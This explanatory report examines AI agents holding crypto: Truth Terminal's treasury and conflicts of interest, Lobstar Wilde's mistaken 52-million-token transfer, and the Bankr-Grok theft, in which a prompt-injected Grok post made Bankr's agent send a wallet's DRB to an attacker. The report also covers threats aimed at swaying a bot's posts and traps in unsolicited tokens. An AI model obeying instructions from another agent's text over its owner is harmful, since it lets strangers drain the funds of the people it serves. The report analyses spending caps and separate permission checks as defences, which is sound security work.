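The bot could not sign transactions in October 2024, according to Blockworks. In a disclosure that month, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would not change its holdings until a "transparent governance process" existed. He had little interest in letting the bot trade, which he called the "least interesting part" of the project.

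The bot could therefore propose ways to use the money but had no authority over it, and even its proposals depended on Ayrey. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among "branches", alternative texts the model generates. According to Walker, the bot can't post without Ayrey's input. Ayrey says he tries to choose the answer that best represents the model's intent, and asks for more answers when it is about to post something truly harmful.

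Choosing among a model's answers gives a person a lot of control. If one in ten answers would endorse a token, someone who generates ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one endorsement, which they can publish as the model's opinion. Ayrey says that practically all the branches endorsed GOAT, in which case his choice made little difference, but readers on X saw only the post he approved.

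The bot's published goals include planting trees, investing in stocks and real estate, and "buying" Marc Andreessen. According to Dodge, it has also repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money in conversation. If Ayrey had accepted, he would have been following the bot's wishes but also approving a payment to himself. A smaller conflict of interest had already arisen with the bitcoin grant. According to MDZ, the first purchase was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey, who controlled the wallet, for access to an image generator.

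In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property because he had found that he was legally responsible for both, as Pandey (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*. Tax was another reason. Lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to the foundation without leaving Ayrey with a large tax bill based on the tokens' quoted value. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, for instance, a gift of tokens quoted at $25 million would create a tax bill of $7.5 million, even if the recipient could sell them for only $1 million.

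Ayrey described the foundation as a temporary guardianship. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that he had assembled a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. A financial committee also discussed the wallet with him, and the foundation could hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips. The press reports of his announcement don't say how many people had to approve a transfer or who could overrule Ayrey.

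The arrangement still seemed unfinished in October 2025, when Walker wrote that the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit that owns the wallets until the law allows AIs to own property. In 2026 MDZ described an AI that had earned $66 million and couldn't spend any of it. The bot does appear never to have received the power to sign transactions, but people had already sold and bought tokens on its behalf. Ayrey has said that he wants the bot to "own itself" eventually. No published plan sets out which smaller powers it might receive first, or what record it would need to earn them.

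### Fifteen million Fartcoin

Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Donations had made Truth Terminal the largest holder, with about 20 million tokens. Early that month Ayrey and the financial committee discussed how to manage the holdings without upsetting the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. They then accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer. People negotiated this sale as a single block, unlike ai16z's automated $500 sales.

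The sale moved 15 million Fartcoin out of the wallet around midday GMT on 21 January. The buyer agreed not to sell in a way that would affect the market price. Ayrey required that the tokens be "held responsibly", as Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. Reports of the deal didn't include the price. The tokens were worth about $21.8 million at the $1.45 quoted on 23 January, but a buyer of such a large block could expect a discount. The remaining 5.1 million Fartcoin went to a new address, and the foundation could sell them later to cover expenses.

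Selling the block into pools could have cost much more than selling it to a private buyer at a discount. If Fartcoin's pools had held 50 million tokens, for example, the sale would have brought in about 77 per cent of the quoted value and cut the price by 41 per cent, including for the 5.1 million tokens that the foundation kept. On those numbers, a private sale at 15 per cent off would have been the better deal.

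Fartcoin's price still fell after Ayrey announced the deal. On 23 January, CoinGape reported that Fartcoin had lost over 16 per cent in 24 hours, while GOAT had gained 16 per cent. Such an announcement can move a price without any tokens entering a pool, because other holders learn that the largest holder has been selling. Crypto prices were also falling that day, so the sale may explain only part of the drop. GOAT's rise against the market is easier to connect to the announcement, since Ayrey had said that part of the proceeds went into GOAT and that he hoped to donate his own GOAT to the bot.

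By selling privately, the treasury avoided driving down the price, but the buyer now has the same problem. If the buyer later sells all 15 million tokens into the pools, the price will fall by the same proportion as it would have in January, unless the pools have grown or new buyers have arrived. Interest in the token could also fade before then.

Other holders had to rely on a promise they couldn't enforce. They didn't know who the buyer was, and the word "responsibly" set no limit on daily sales. The buyer could have kept the promise and still pushed the price down by betting against Fartcoin in a futures market. A smart contract that released a fixed number of tokens each day would have been more reliable, although the buyer would probably have paid less for locked tokens.

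Some Fartcoin connected with the deal may have reached the open market almost at once. Around the time of the announcement, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth about $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. According to Vasileva, many observers thought the trader was connected to Truth Terminal. The amounts are consistent with this, since adding 3.07 million GOAT to the bot's original 1.93 million gives 5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the supply, and Vasileva puts the bot's holding at "around 0.5%". This evidence is circumstantial, because her figure is rounded and the bot may have received other GOAT.

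At CoinGape's quoted price, the GOAT from that swap was worth about $970,000, a fifth less than the Fartcoin exchanged for it. Price impact and price changes between the swap and the report could explain some of the difference. Holding the GOAT then lost money, as the token's market value had settled at around $80 million by October 2025, down about 75 per cent from its level on 23 January.

### When the holder's posts move the price

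Truth Terminal held tokens whose prices depended partly on what it posted. Every $100 million added to GOAT's market value raised the quoted value of the bot's first 1.93 million tokens by $193,000 and that of Ayrey's 1.25 million by $125,000. Ayrey also approved the posts, so he had a conflict of interest. A post that raised the value of his tokens might mislead the bot's followers.

Ayrey dealt with this mainly by disclosing his tokens and promising not to trade them. In his statement, he said that he knew too much about how the bot worked to trade fairly, and that he had put no information into its prompts. The promise ruled out the most obvious way to profit, selling just after an enthusiastic post, but he could still benefit from a higher price if he sold later. His plan to donate the tokens would have gone further, but he set no date.

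The foundation also had a conflict of interest. It bought GOAT, the token that the bot had endorsed, and the price rose 16 per cent when Ayrey announced the purchase. The rise added about $220,000 to the quoted value of 5 million GOAT. If Ayrey still had all his own tokens, they gained about $54,000. The buyer and those involved in the decision also knew about the Fartcoin sale before the public did. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of them traded on this knowledge, but a treasury whose agent can move markets needs a rule against such trading and another on how soon to disclose a sale.

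Donors have strong reasons to use such an agent for advertising. Someone who creates 100 million tokens and sends the bot 10 million needs the price to rise by only 11 per cent for the remaining 90 million to be worth as much as all 100 million were before. The donor's real cost is even lower, since making the tokens costs a few dollars. Scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, according to Dodge, and constantly pestered it to mention them. The political scientist Kevin Munger told Walker that the project points towards the use of such tools "to convince people to send their owners money".

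Some people tried to sway the bot with threats. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey was approving posts at the time, his review did not stop this one. He later added a filter that reduced the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

A thief can also profit from an agent's audience without touching its wallet. On 29 October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. The bot's account and the crypto wallets were safe, but Ayrey needed three days to recover his own account. A cap on transfers would not have prevented the damage, because the attackers relied on his followers' trust rather than his private keys.

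An operator could forbid the agent from mentioning any token it holds, but then anyone could stop the agent from discussing a token by sending it some. A ban on mentioning tokens at all would be simpler. It would have been a real loss for Truth Terminal, though, because its jokes about Goatse were hard to separate from its praise of GOAT.

### Gifts that cannot be sold

Some tokens are programmed to trap their holders. The simplest kind is the honeypot, which people can buy but not sell. Purchases push up the quoted price, and ordinary holders cannot bring it down by selling. If buyers put $50,000 into a pool that began with $100,000, the price rises by 125 per cent. An agent that received the token as a gift would record a large gain that it could never collect, and if it ranked its assets by quoted value, the token could appear among the best in its wallet.

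Other tokens charge a tax on transfers. If the tax is 30 per cent, a holder who sends 1,000 tokens to a pool gets paid for 700, even when the pool is deep. A slippage limit of 5 per cent would stop the sale if the quote had ignored the tax. An agent that loosened its limit after each failed sale would eventually accept the loss. Some issuers can also raise the tax after people have bought.

An issuer may keep the power to freeze a holder's tokens, so that the owner can see them but not move them. On Solana, a token's creator can reserve this power from the start. Issuers of dollar-backed tokens use it legitimately to stop thieves from moving stolen money. But an anonymous creator who keeps this power over an unsolicited memecoin can block the agent from selling it at any time.

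Marino and colleagues found that most new tokens on one version of Uniswap were manipulation schemes, a sign of how hostile this market is. Their study covers manipulation in general, on a different blockchain from Truth Terminal's main wallet, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many of 500 donated tokens are traps. The share could be higher in a famous wallet than among new tokens as a whole, because people who send unsolicited tokens choose their targets.

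An agent can catch some traps by selling a small amount of a token from an isolated account with little in it and checking that the money arrives. But the token's program may allow small sales and block large ones, and the issuer can freeze the account or raise the tax after the test, so the operator also needs to check what powers the issuer has kept. Because a token can pass both checks and still have almost no buyers, it is safest to value an unsolicited gift at zero in the agent's accounts until somebody pays for it. By that rule, Truth Terminal's $25 million of BORI would have added nothing to its treasury.

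## Lobstar Wilde: a mistaken transfer in the agent's first days

Lobstar Wilde could spend the tokens that strangers sent it, unlike Truth Terminal, whose keys were held by people. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave Lobstar Wilde its own wallet in February 2026. Within three days, the agent had sent a stranger its whole holding of one token, about 52.4 million units, while trying to give away roughly $300. Pash explained the mistake in a retrospective, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he signed with his screen name, pashpashpash.

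### From a sealed box to an open wallet

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents. For several weeks it could read and write but had no money and could talk only to him. Then, by his own account, he got bored, and in a single week he gave it $50,000 in SOL, an account on X, and access to trading programs so it could trade on its own. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates his announcement of the wallet to 20 February.

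The agent's task was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Pash told it to "make no mistakes", but that instruction did not limit what it could do. According to SolanaFloor, he thought developers should shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. The agent went from having no authority over money to being allowed to trade and withdraw it, without a period of low transaction limits in between.

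Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, directed trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent about 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began regularly answering people who begged for money on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post a mocking comment.

On Sunday 22 February Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. It had tried to use a tool whose name was over 200 characters long, and the company serving the language model rejected every request that contained the faulty message. Pash had to start a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory of the conversation. He told it to catch up by reading their old exchanges, and it soon behaved as before.

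A user called treasure David then wrote that a lobster had given his uncle tetanus and that he needed 4 SOL for the treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and sent him every LOBSTAR token it had. HodlFM (2026) puts the transfer at 4:32 pm UTC. The recipient may not have been poor, as his address reportedly already held around $50,000.

### Why the agent sent everything

In a retrospective, Pash attributes the mistake to a lost record of the balance. The agent checked its wallet after buying the tokens but not before. It no longer had a record of the earlier gift, so it treated the whole balance of 52 million LOBSTAR as the tokens it had just bought.

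OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the agent to save anything important to disk before summarising the older messages. The crash bypassed this step. The agent's personality, notes and list of tools were already on disk and survived, but the agent had never written down the size of the gift.

This doesn't fully explain the error. After the restart, the agent read old transcripts and picked up its habit of tipping beggars from them. Pash says the earlier balance checks took place in the same conversation, so the transcripts may have included the balance. The agent either missed it or read a version that left it out. The agent didn't need the transcripts anyway, because the ledger would have shown the balance before the purchase.

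A user called Branch offered a competing explanation on the day of the transfer. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers, which software converts using each token's number of decimal places. LOBSTAR has six. Software that used nine would read 52.439 million tokens as 52,439, which Branch valued at 4 SOL, or $366. Branch said the nine came from USDC, a dollar-backed token, but USDC has six decimals on Solana. SOL has nine, so the explanation still works if the agent applied SOL's decimals to LOBSTAR. ForkLog (2026) describes the mistake as a misreading of a raw response from an API, the interface through which programs exchange data.

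The main evidence for a decimal error is that the agent sent about a thousand times too much, but any mistake that sent its whole holding would have done the same, because the holding was worth a few hundred thousand dollars and the intended gift a few hundred. The agent had also sent sensible amounts of the same token before the crash, and it later sent people about $500 of LOBSTAR at a time. A persistent fault in its decimal handling should have affected those gifts too. The mistake came soon after the restart, as we would expect if Pash's explanation is right, and Pash had access to the agent's logs, while Branch was working from the public transfer.

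The two errors could have happened together. At the market price, $300 would have bought about 60,000 tokens, so an agent that saw a balance of 52 million should have noticed that it was about 800 times too large. A misplaced decimal point would have made the balance look like a normal purchase. But Pash says the agent saw 52 million, and language models do overlook discrepancies of this size.

*AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) presents the thousandfold version as fact. The article is from 23 February, the day Pash announced his retrospective. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misunderstood request. That summary is AI-generated and fits the facts poorly, since the agent understood the request well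 enough to buy about the right amount.

Some users suspected a publicity stunt. The incident brought the agent attention and fees, but HodlFM found nothing to confirm the suspicion, and the ledger can't show whether a transfer was deliberate.

### What the tokens were worth

The press valued the same tokens at either $250,000 or about $442,000, mostly because outlets looked up the price at different times. ForkLog gives $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 at the time of writing. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* and Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* also report that the value rose after the transfer. In its post about the mistake, the agent called the gift "a quarter million dollars".

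HodlFM's article and COIN360 (2026) instead give about $441,800 as the value at the time. That works out to $0.0084 per token and, with a supply of about 1 billion, a market value of $8.4 million. HodlFM's post on X reported a transfer of $250,000 and a later rebound to "$8M+", so the $441,800 figure seems to use a price from after the rebound.

The lower figure is approximate. The outlets may have copied it from the agent, whose post also said it had meant to send "four dollars", although the request was for 4 SOL. Branch's conversion implies a holding worth $366,000. The price was moving so fast that each of these figures could have been right at some point that day.

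The recipient began selling within minutes and received about $40,000. SolanaFloor and HodlFM, both citing on-chain data, report that he sold all the tokens in about 15 minutes, though SolanaFloor adds "reportedly". Cryptoast says he sold only some of them.

The reported prices give some support to Cryptoast's account. In a constant-product pool, a seller's average price is the square root of the product of the prices before and after the sale. Valuing the holding at $250,000 puts LOBSTAR's starting price at about $0.0048. According to HodlFM's post, the token's market value then crashed to around $600,000, or $0.0006 per token. These prices give an average of about $0.0017, so selling the full holding would have brought in about $89,000. To receive $40,000, the recipient would have sold only about 24 million tokens, or 45 per cent of the holding.

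A full sale for $40,000 in a pool of this kind would have cut the price by about 97 per cent. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar token price recovers 488% after 52M token mishap* (2026) reports a fall of 80 per cent, though it is a short item from an aggregator. The true low may have lasted only seconds and gone unreported. Other holders might also have seen the transfer and sold first, so that the recipient started from a much lower price. Two outlets say the ledger shows a full sale. This is better evidence than a calculation from rough prices, so a full sale is more likely but not certain.

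If he sold everything, he received 16 per cent of the tokens' quoted value at the time of the transfer. If he sold 45 per cent, he received 35 per cent of those tokens' quoted value of about $113,000. His $40,000 is 9 per cent of $442,000, but the $442,000 is based on a price that the token reached only after he had sold.

Pash's headline puts the agent's loss at $450,000, but if the agent had tried to sell the tokens that afternoon, it would have used the same pool as the recipient. It gave up closer to $40,000 or $90,000 in cash, plus the chance of a later gain. After more buyers arrived, SolanaFloor valued the tokens at almost $550,000.

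### A stake that strangers could raise

A small wallet balance caps an agent's losses, because the agent can't send what it doesn't have. But anyone can add to the wallet, so if nothing else limits the agent, the possible loss can rise above the $50,000 that Pash may have thought was the most he could lose.

The gift of LOBSTAR was quoted at about five times the value of the original stake when the agent sent it away. The agent's authority had grown without any decision by Pash, because he had let it spend whatever was in a wallet and other people added to it. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) claims that the wallet reached $1.1 million within a day of activation, with $661,000 of that in LOBSTAR. If so, Pash's own money made up less than 5 per cent of what the agent controlled.

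The growth was smaller in realisable value. If the whole gift would have sold for only $40,000, it added 80 per cent to the stake. Fees can matter more, because a wallet that collects them in SOL can spend them at close to full value. SolanaFloor reports that LOBSTAR traded about $42 million in the 24 hours after the mistake. A fee of 0.6 per cent on that volume would come to about $250,000. Pash wrote that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, six times what he had put in, so the publicity from the mistake had increased the amount the agent could lose in another.

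Another agent, Owockibot, had a worse security failure the same month when it exposed its private keys, but it lost far less, about $2,100, because its balance was small. A spending cap in the agent's own software would not have helped, since a thief with the keys can sign transfers without using that software. If strangers had sent Owockibot a valuable gift before the leak, its balance would no longer have been small enough to limit the loss.

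An operator who relies on a small balance therefore has to keep it small. A program can move anything above a set amount to an account that the agent can't use, and the operator can direct trading fees there from the start. Gifts are harder to separate when they arrive in a token that the agent also buys. An allowlist that included LOBSTAR would have let the agent keep tipping people but left the 52 million tokens within its reach. The operator would need to cap the agent's holding of each token and move the excess to the outside account.

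### Which checks would have stopped it

A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped this one at any of the reported valuations, including the $40,000 the recipient got, and still allowed the usual tips. Wallets with such caps were already on sale. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, had announced wallets with limits per transaction and per session on 11 February.

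A dollar cap depends on a correct token count and price. If the program enforcing the cap had made the decimal error that Branch suspected, it would have calculated the transfer as 52,439 tokens worth about $250 and allowed it. The program should look up the token's decimals on the ledger instead of accepting a figure from the agent.

A cap in tokens needs no price, but its dollar value changes with the market. Here is how a $500 cap and a cap of 100,000 tokens would have compared at LOBSTAR's approximate prices that weekend:

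| Moment | Price | Tokens allowed by a $500 cap | Value of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer | $0.0048 | 105,000 | $480 |
| Low after the sale | $0.0006 | 833,000 | $60 |
| First rebound | $0.0084 | 59,000 | $840 |
| Later high | $0.011 | 45,000 | $1,100 |

At the lowest price, the token cap would have blocked an ordinary $300 tip. A looser cap of 1 million tokens would have allowed normal gifts at all of these prices and still kept about 98 per cent of the holding in the wallet. This cap would also still work if the token's quoted price collapsed to almost nothing, when a $500 cap could allow the agent to send its whole balance. Using both caps is safer than using either one, as long as the operator sets the token cap separately for each asset, since a limit of 1 million SOL would not have restrained this agent.

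Neither cap limits the number of transfers. An agent that tips 100 strangers $500 each can give away $50,000 in a day, so the operator also needs a cap on the daily total.

An hour's delay on transfers to new recipients would have helped only if somebody looked at the pending transfer. The agent's gifts went to strangers, so the delay would have applied to nearly all of them. Pash learned of the mistake after the tokens had gone, when people on X began tagging him. A delay would have worked if the wallet had also alerted him to any transfer above, say, $1,000 and cancelled it unless he approved.

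The simplest check was to subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after it, which would have given about 60,000 tokens. Pash says in his retrospective that he knew to do this, but he had left it to the agent. The wallet's software could have done the subtraction and let the agent send only what it had just bought. The agent could also have avoided the calculation by sending the 4 SOL the man had asked for.

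## Bankr and Grok: a wallet that obeyed another AI's posts

Bankr is a crypto trading service whose agent carries out orders written in plain language, such as a request to swap $50 of one token for another. Customers can write to it on its website, on Telegram or in public posts on X, and Bankr says the same agent handles all three. On 4 May 2026 the agent sent about 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, to a stranger. This was a theft, unlike the transfer that February in which Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away by mistake.

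Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its agent, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying it held no keys to Grok's wallet. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered it either. Grok's posts controlled the wallet, and anyone on X can prompt Grok to post.

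The wallet became valuable through a token that Grok had named. On 7 March 2025 an X user asked Grok for a name, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user created the token through Bankr. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, reports that the total market value of DRB reached $38 million within three days. Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator, so it received a share of the trading fees in both DRB and ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency.

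Later that day, another user manipulated Grok into triggering a payout of about 4 ETH from these fees. Bankr announced that its agent would stop responding to Grok. The wallet had collected over $600,000 more in fees by the time Peaster's article appeared shortly afterwards.

### An order from nobody

Fourteen months later, an attacker used much the same method. He got Grok to publish a reply that contained a payment request, and Bankr's agent carried it out as if the wallet's owner had made it, so he didn't need a private key. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in text that a language model is only supposed to read or process.

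Checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because the reply came from Grok's account. Bankr needed to verify that the owner wanted the payment, and a public chatbot's post can't show that when strangers influence what it writes. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that Grok was doing ordinary chatbot work. The reply was dangerous only because another system with the power to move money treated it as an order. A trading agent that reads emails or market commentary has the same weakness if it can't tell instructions in the text from its operator's.

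OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. These are quoted values, and the attacker may have received less for the tokens. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports, from an X user's account, that the attacker sold them almost immediately.

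0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB holders. Some reports describe the remaining 20 per cent, worth about $35,000 at the $174,000 valuation, as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force objected, calling the incident theft and saying that the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details. It is unclear whether he returned tokens or the proceeds of selling them. If the sale raised 90 per cent of the quoted value, for example, 80 per cent of the proceeds would be 72 per cent of what the wallet had lost.

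A limit outside the language model could have stopped the payment however the attacker worded the request. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing each payment's recipient and amount with a mandate registered in advance. By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default caps of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Under the daily cap, the attacker would have needed 348 days to take $174,000. But the allowlist of recipients was still off by default, so a thief could keep taking $500 a day from a wallet that nobody watched.

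After the theft, Bankr also recommended restricting API keys, the credentials that let other programs send orders to its agent. According to Bankr, owners could already limit a key to certain internet addresses in April, although keys accepted all addresses by default. Such a limit would not have stopped the theft, because the order arrived in a post on X. Bankr offered a switch that turns off orders from X replies, which would have stopped it, but Grok's wallet had no administrator to use the switch, so its safety depended on Bankr's defaults.

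### Who sent the membership token?

Several reports say the attacker first needed to widen the wallet's transfer rights. Bankr's membership programme, Bankr Club, used 1,000 unique tokens, called non-fungible tokens (NFTs), as membership cards. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker gave one to Grok's wallet, and this activated the agent's full transfer powers.

The evidence that the attacker sent the NFT is thin. John names the address that supposedly sent it, but relies on the same X user. Her article includes the ledger record of the DRB transfer but not of the gift. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* also says that the attacker sent the NFT, citing a blog post. But CryptoSlate says he found it already in the wallet, as does The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, a Russian report based on CryptoSlate's.

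These versions may be compatible, since he could have sent the NFT well before the theft. The sender's identity is still unproven, and a fan or someone at Bankr could also have sent it. The ledger should show which address sent the NFT and when, but linking that address to the attacker would take further evidence.

What the NFT allowed the wallet to do is also uncertain. Under Bankr's April guidance, Club members got 1,000 messages a day instead of 100. In June, a Bankr help page described the original NFTs as commemorative collectibles that did not grant membership, which now required a paid subscription. Bankr may have changed the rules after the theft. But Grok's wallet had already paid out 4 ETH in March 2025, before the Club opened, so transfers didn't require membership then.

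If the press accounts are right, a stranger could give the agent new powers by sending its wallet a token. Such a token is more dangerous than the unwanted gifts that enlarged Lobstar Wilde's balance, because it can remove the limits meant to protect everything else in the wallet. A service can prevent this by ignoring a membership token until the owner accepts it, and by requiring the same approval for that acceptance as for any other increase in the agent's authority.

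### A block lost in a rewrite

There is better evidence that a software update widened the agent's authority. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version ignored Grok's replies, to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another. When the developers rewrote the agent, they left this block out. The missing block was probably the one Bankr had announced after the first theft in March 2025. Bankr added a stronger block after the second theft.

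Staged authority also lets an operator tighten limits, as Bankr did in 2025 when it stopped accepting Grok's orders after one bad day. A later rewrite of Bankr's agent let Grok give orders again, although its record had not improved. The change was easy to miss because the restriction was part of the agent's code. If Bankr had kept permissions in a separate program, replacing the agent would not have changed them, and the developers could have compared them before and after the update.

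They could also have tested the new version against past attacks. A test post from Grok's account, asking for a tiny payment from a nearly empty wallet, would have revealed the missing block. Such tests only catch known attacks, so a substantially new version should also start again with low spending limits. A service that updates its agent every week might then never leave the first stage. It could instead let the new version propose trades alongside the old one, without signing any, until it had handled enough orders correctly.

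The model behind an agent can change even without an update. Bankr's help page from June says customers can choose among several companies' language models, and a choice made on the website also applies to orders on X. If a customer's prepaid credit runs out, the agent switches to a default model and processes the message anyway. A customer who raised the caps after months of good trades by one model could therefore end up giving the same authority to a model with no trading record.

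### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The company stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds", according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026).

Estimates of the loss differ partly because some are totals and others are for a single wallet. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) gives a total of $150,000, but Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed to have lost that much from a single wallet. If one of those claims is accurate and any other wallet lost money, the total must be higher than $150,000. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the total at $170,000 or more.

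ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Bankr Wallets Compromised in Social Engineering Attack, $440,000 Stolen* (2026) gives the highest figure, over $440,000. According to Bitcoinist, $440,000 was the combined balance of three addresses that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, had linked to the attacker. That balance could include money from other sources and exclude anything the attacker had already moved. Bitcoinist found no confirmed total.

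The cause is also unconfirmed. Yu thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent, and The Merkle reports this as established. But Yu's post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's X account. Bankr uses that account for both company announcements and the agent's automated answers. If the agent wrote the reply, it may have repeated what people were already saying about the earlier theft.

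Another trick involving Grok would not easily explain how the attacker reached 14 wallets. Grok's posts were supposed to control only Grok's wallet, so Bankr would have had to accept them as orders for other people's wallets, a far more serious fault than the one in early May. The attacker would also have had to get past the stronger block that Bankr said it had just added.

Some evidence instead suggests that the thieves stole private keys. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur whose wallet was among the 14, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to create new wallets with new recovery phrases on clean devices and to check their computers for malware. That advice makes sense if thieves have the keys, but Bankr might also have given it as a precaution before it knew what had happened.

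### Ether taken, memecoins left

Allred's wallet was connected to a project called Kelly Claude AI assistant. He reported that the thief took the wallet's ether and left its memecoins. The thief may have left them because thinly traded tokens are much harder to sell than ether.

Another victim seems to have lost tokens too. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* describes an exchange in which the agent reported that a user's balances of USDC and BNKR, the token Bankr accepts for subscriptions, were zero. If the thief emptied both, he was choosing among tokens rather than ignoring them all. He may have used a program that collected only a short list of assets, or Bankr may have halted transactions before he could finish. Transfers on Base, the blockchain that held Grok's DRB, also normally require a small fee in ether, so taking all the ether first can make the other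 tokens harder to move.

Operators can't rely on thin trading to deter thieves. DRB was a memecoin too, and the attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens in early May and sold them almost at once. A sale at half the quoted price would still have brought him about $87,000.

A thief who takes only the ether can also take a larger share of a treasury's realisable value than of its quoted value. Suppose a treasury holds $20,000 of ether and memecoins quoted at $80,000 that would sell for $30,000. Losing the ether reduces the quoted value by 20 per cent but the realisable value by 40 per cent. The owner may also have to add ether to pay the fees for selling the memecoins.

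## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading twelve memecoins

In DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trial in early 2026, 3,505 agents traded the same twelve memecoins against each other with real money, whereas Bankr's agent handled one customer's wallet at a time. DXRG, a company that builds experimental crypto markets, wrote the rules and ran the software. Each agent could trade only within a restricted account.

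The people who built the market also wrote the main study of it, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on their company's internal logs as well as the public ledger. Outsiders can check the trades on the ledger, but they have to rely on the paper's account of the tests before launch.

DXRG (2026) scheduled DX Terminal Pro to launch on the Base blockchain on 24 February. Each user deposited ether in a vault, a smart contract that held only that user's money, and an agent used it to trade twelve memecoins with names such as FEET and POOPCOIN. From the seventh day, the system removed the token with the lowest market value at set intervals until one was left, a process DXRG called "reaping".

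By 26 February more than 1,500 traders had deposited $6.1 million, according to DXRG (2026). Barton and colleagues report more than 5,000 ETH deployed, about $20 million of trading and roughly 300,000 on-chain actions over the whole trial. If nearly all of those actions were trades, the average trade was about $67 and the average vault made 86 trades. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) lists sixteen tokens and over 36,000 agents. Sixteen was the planned number of tokens, and the agent count probably comes from an earlier simulation.

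Every swap cost 2.3 per cent: a 2 per cent protocol fee and 0.3 per cent for the pool's depositors. An agent that bought a token and sold it again paid these fees twice and lost about 4.5 per cent. Ignoring price impact, the token's price had to rise by nearly 4.8 per cent for the agent to break even.

### From a slider to a settled trade

Users set five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, to tell their agent how often to trade, how much to spend at a time, how much risk to take, how long to hold a token and how widely to spread its money. They could also write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry date.

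A user could deposit 1 ETH, move the Trade Size slider to 5 and set a maximum trade of 20 per cent. The blockchain recorded these settings, and about every five minutes DXRG's software put them into a prompt for the language model, along with current prices and trading volumes, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions. All 3,505 agents used the same model, Qwen3, which had to output exactly one action: buy, sell or observe (do nothing).

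In the live trial, agents with Trade Size set to 5 spent about 95 per cent of their available ether on a purchase. If the agent in the example proposes to spend 0.95 ETH, a program outside the model blocks the trade because it exceeds the 20 per cent maximum. On its next turn, the agent might propose 0.2 ETH instead. The program checks that the token is on the allowlist, the vault has enough money and the order is within the slippage limit. It then sends the order to the vault's contract, which makes the swap in a Uniswap pool.

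The model could misread some of these controls but could not get round others:

| Control | Setting | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders | 1 to 5 | The model's reading of the prompt |
| Written strategies | Free text | The model's reading of the prompt |
| Wait before buying back a token just sold | About 40 minutes | The model's reading of the prompt |
| Maximum trade | 5 to 100 per cent of available ether | A program outside the model |
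| Slippage limit | 0.1 to 50 per cent | A program outside the model |
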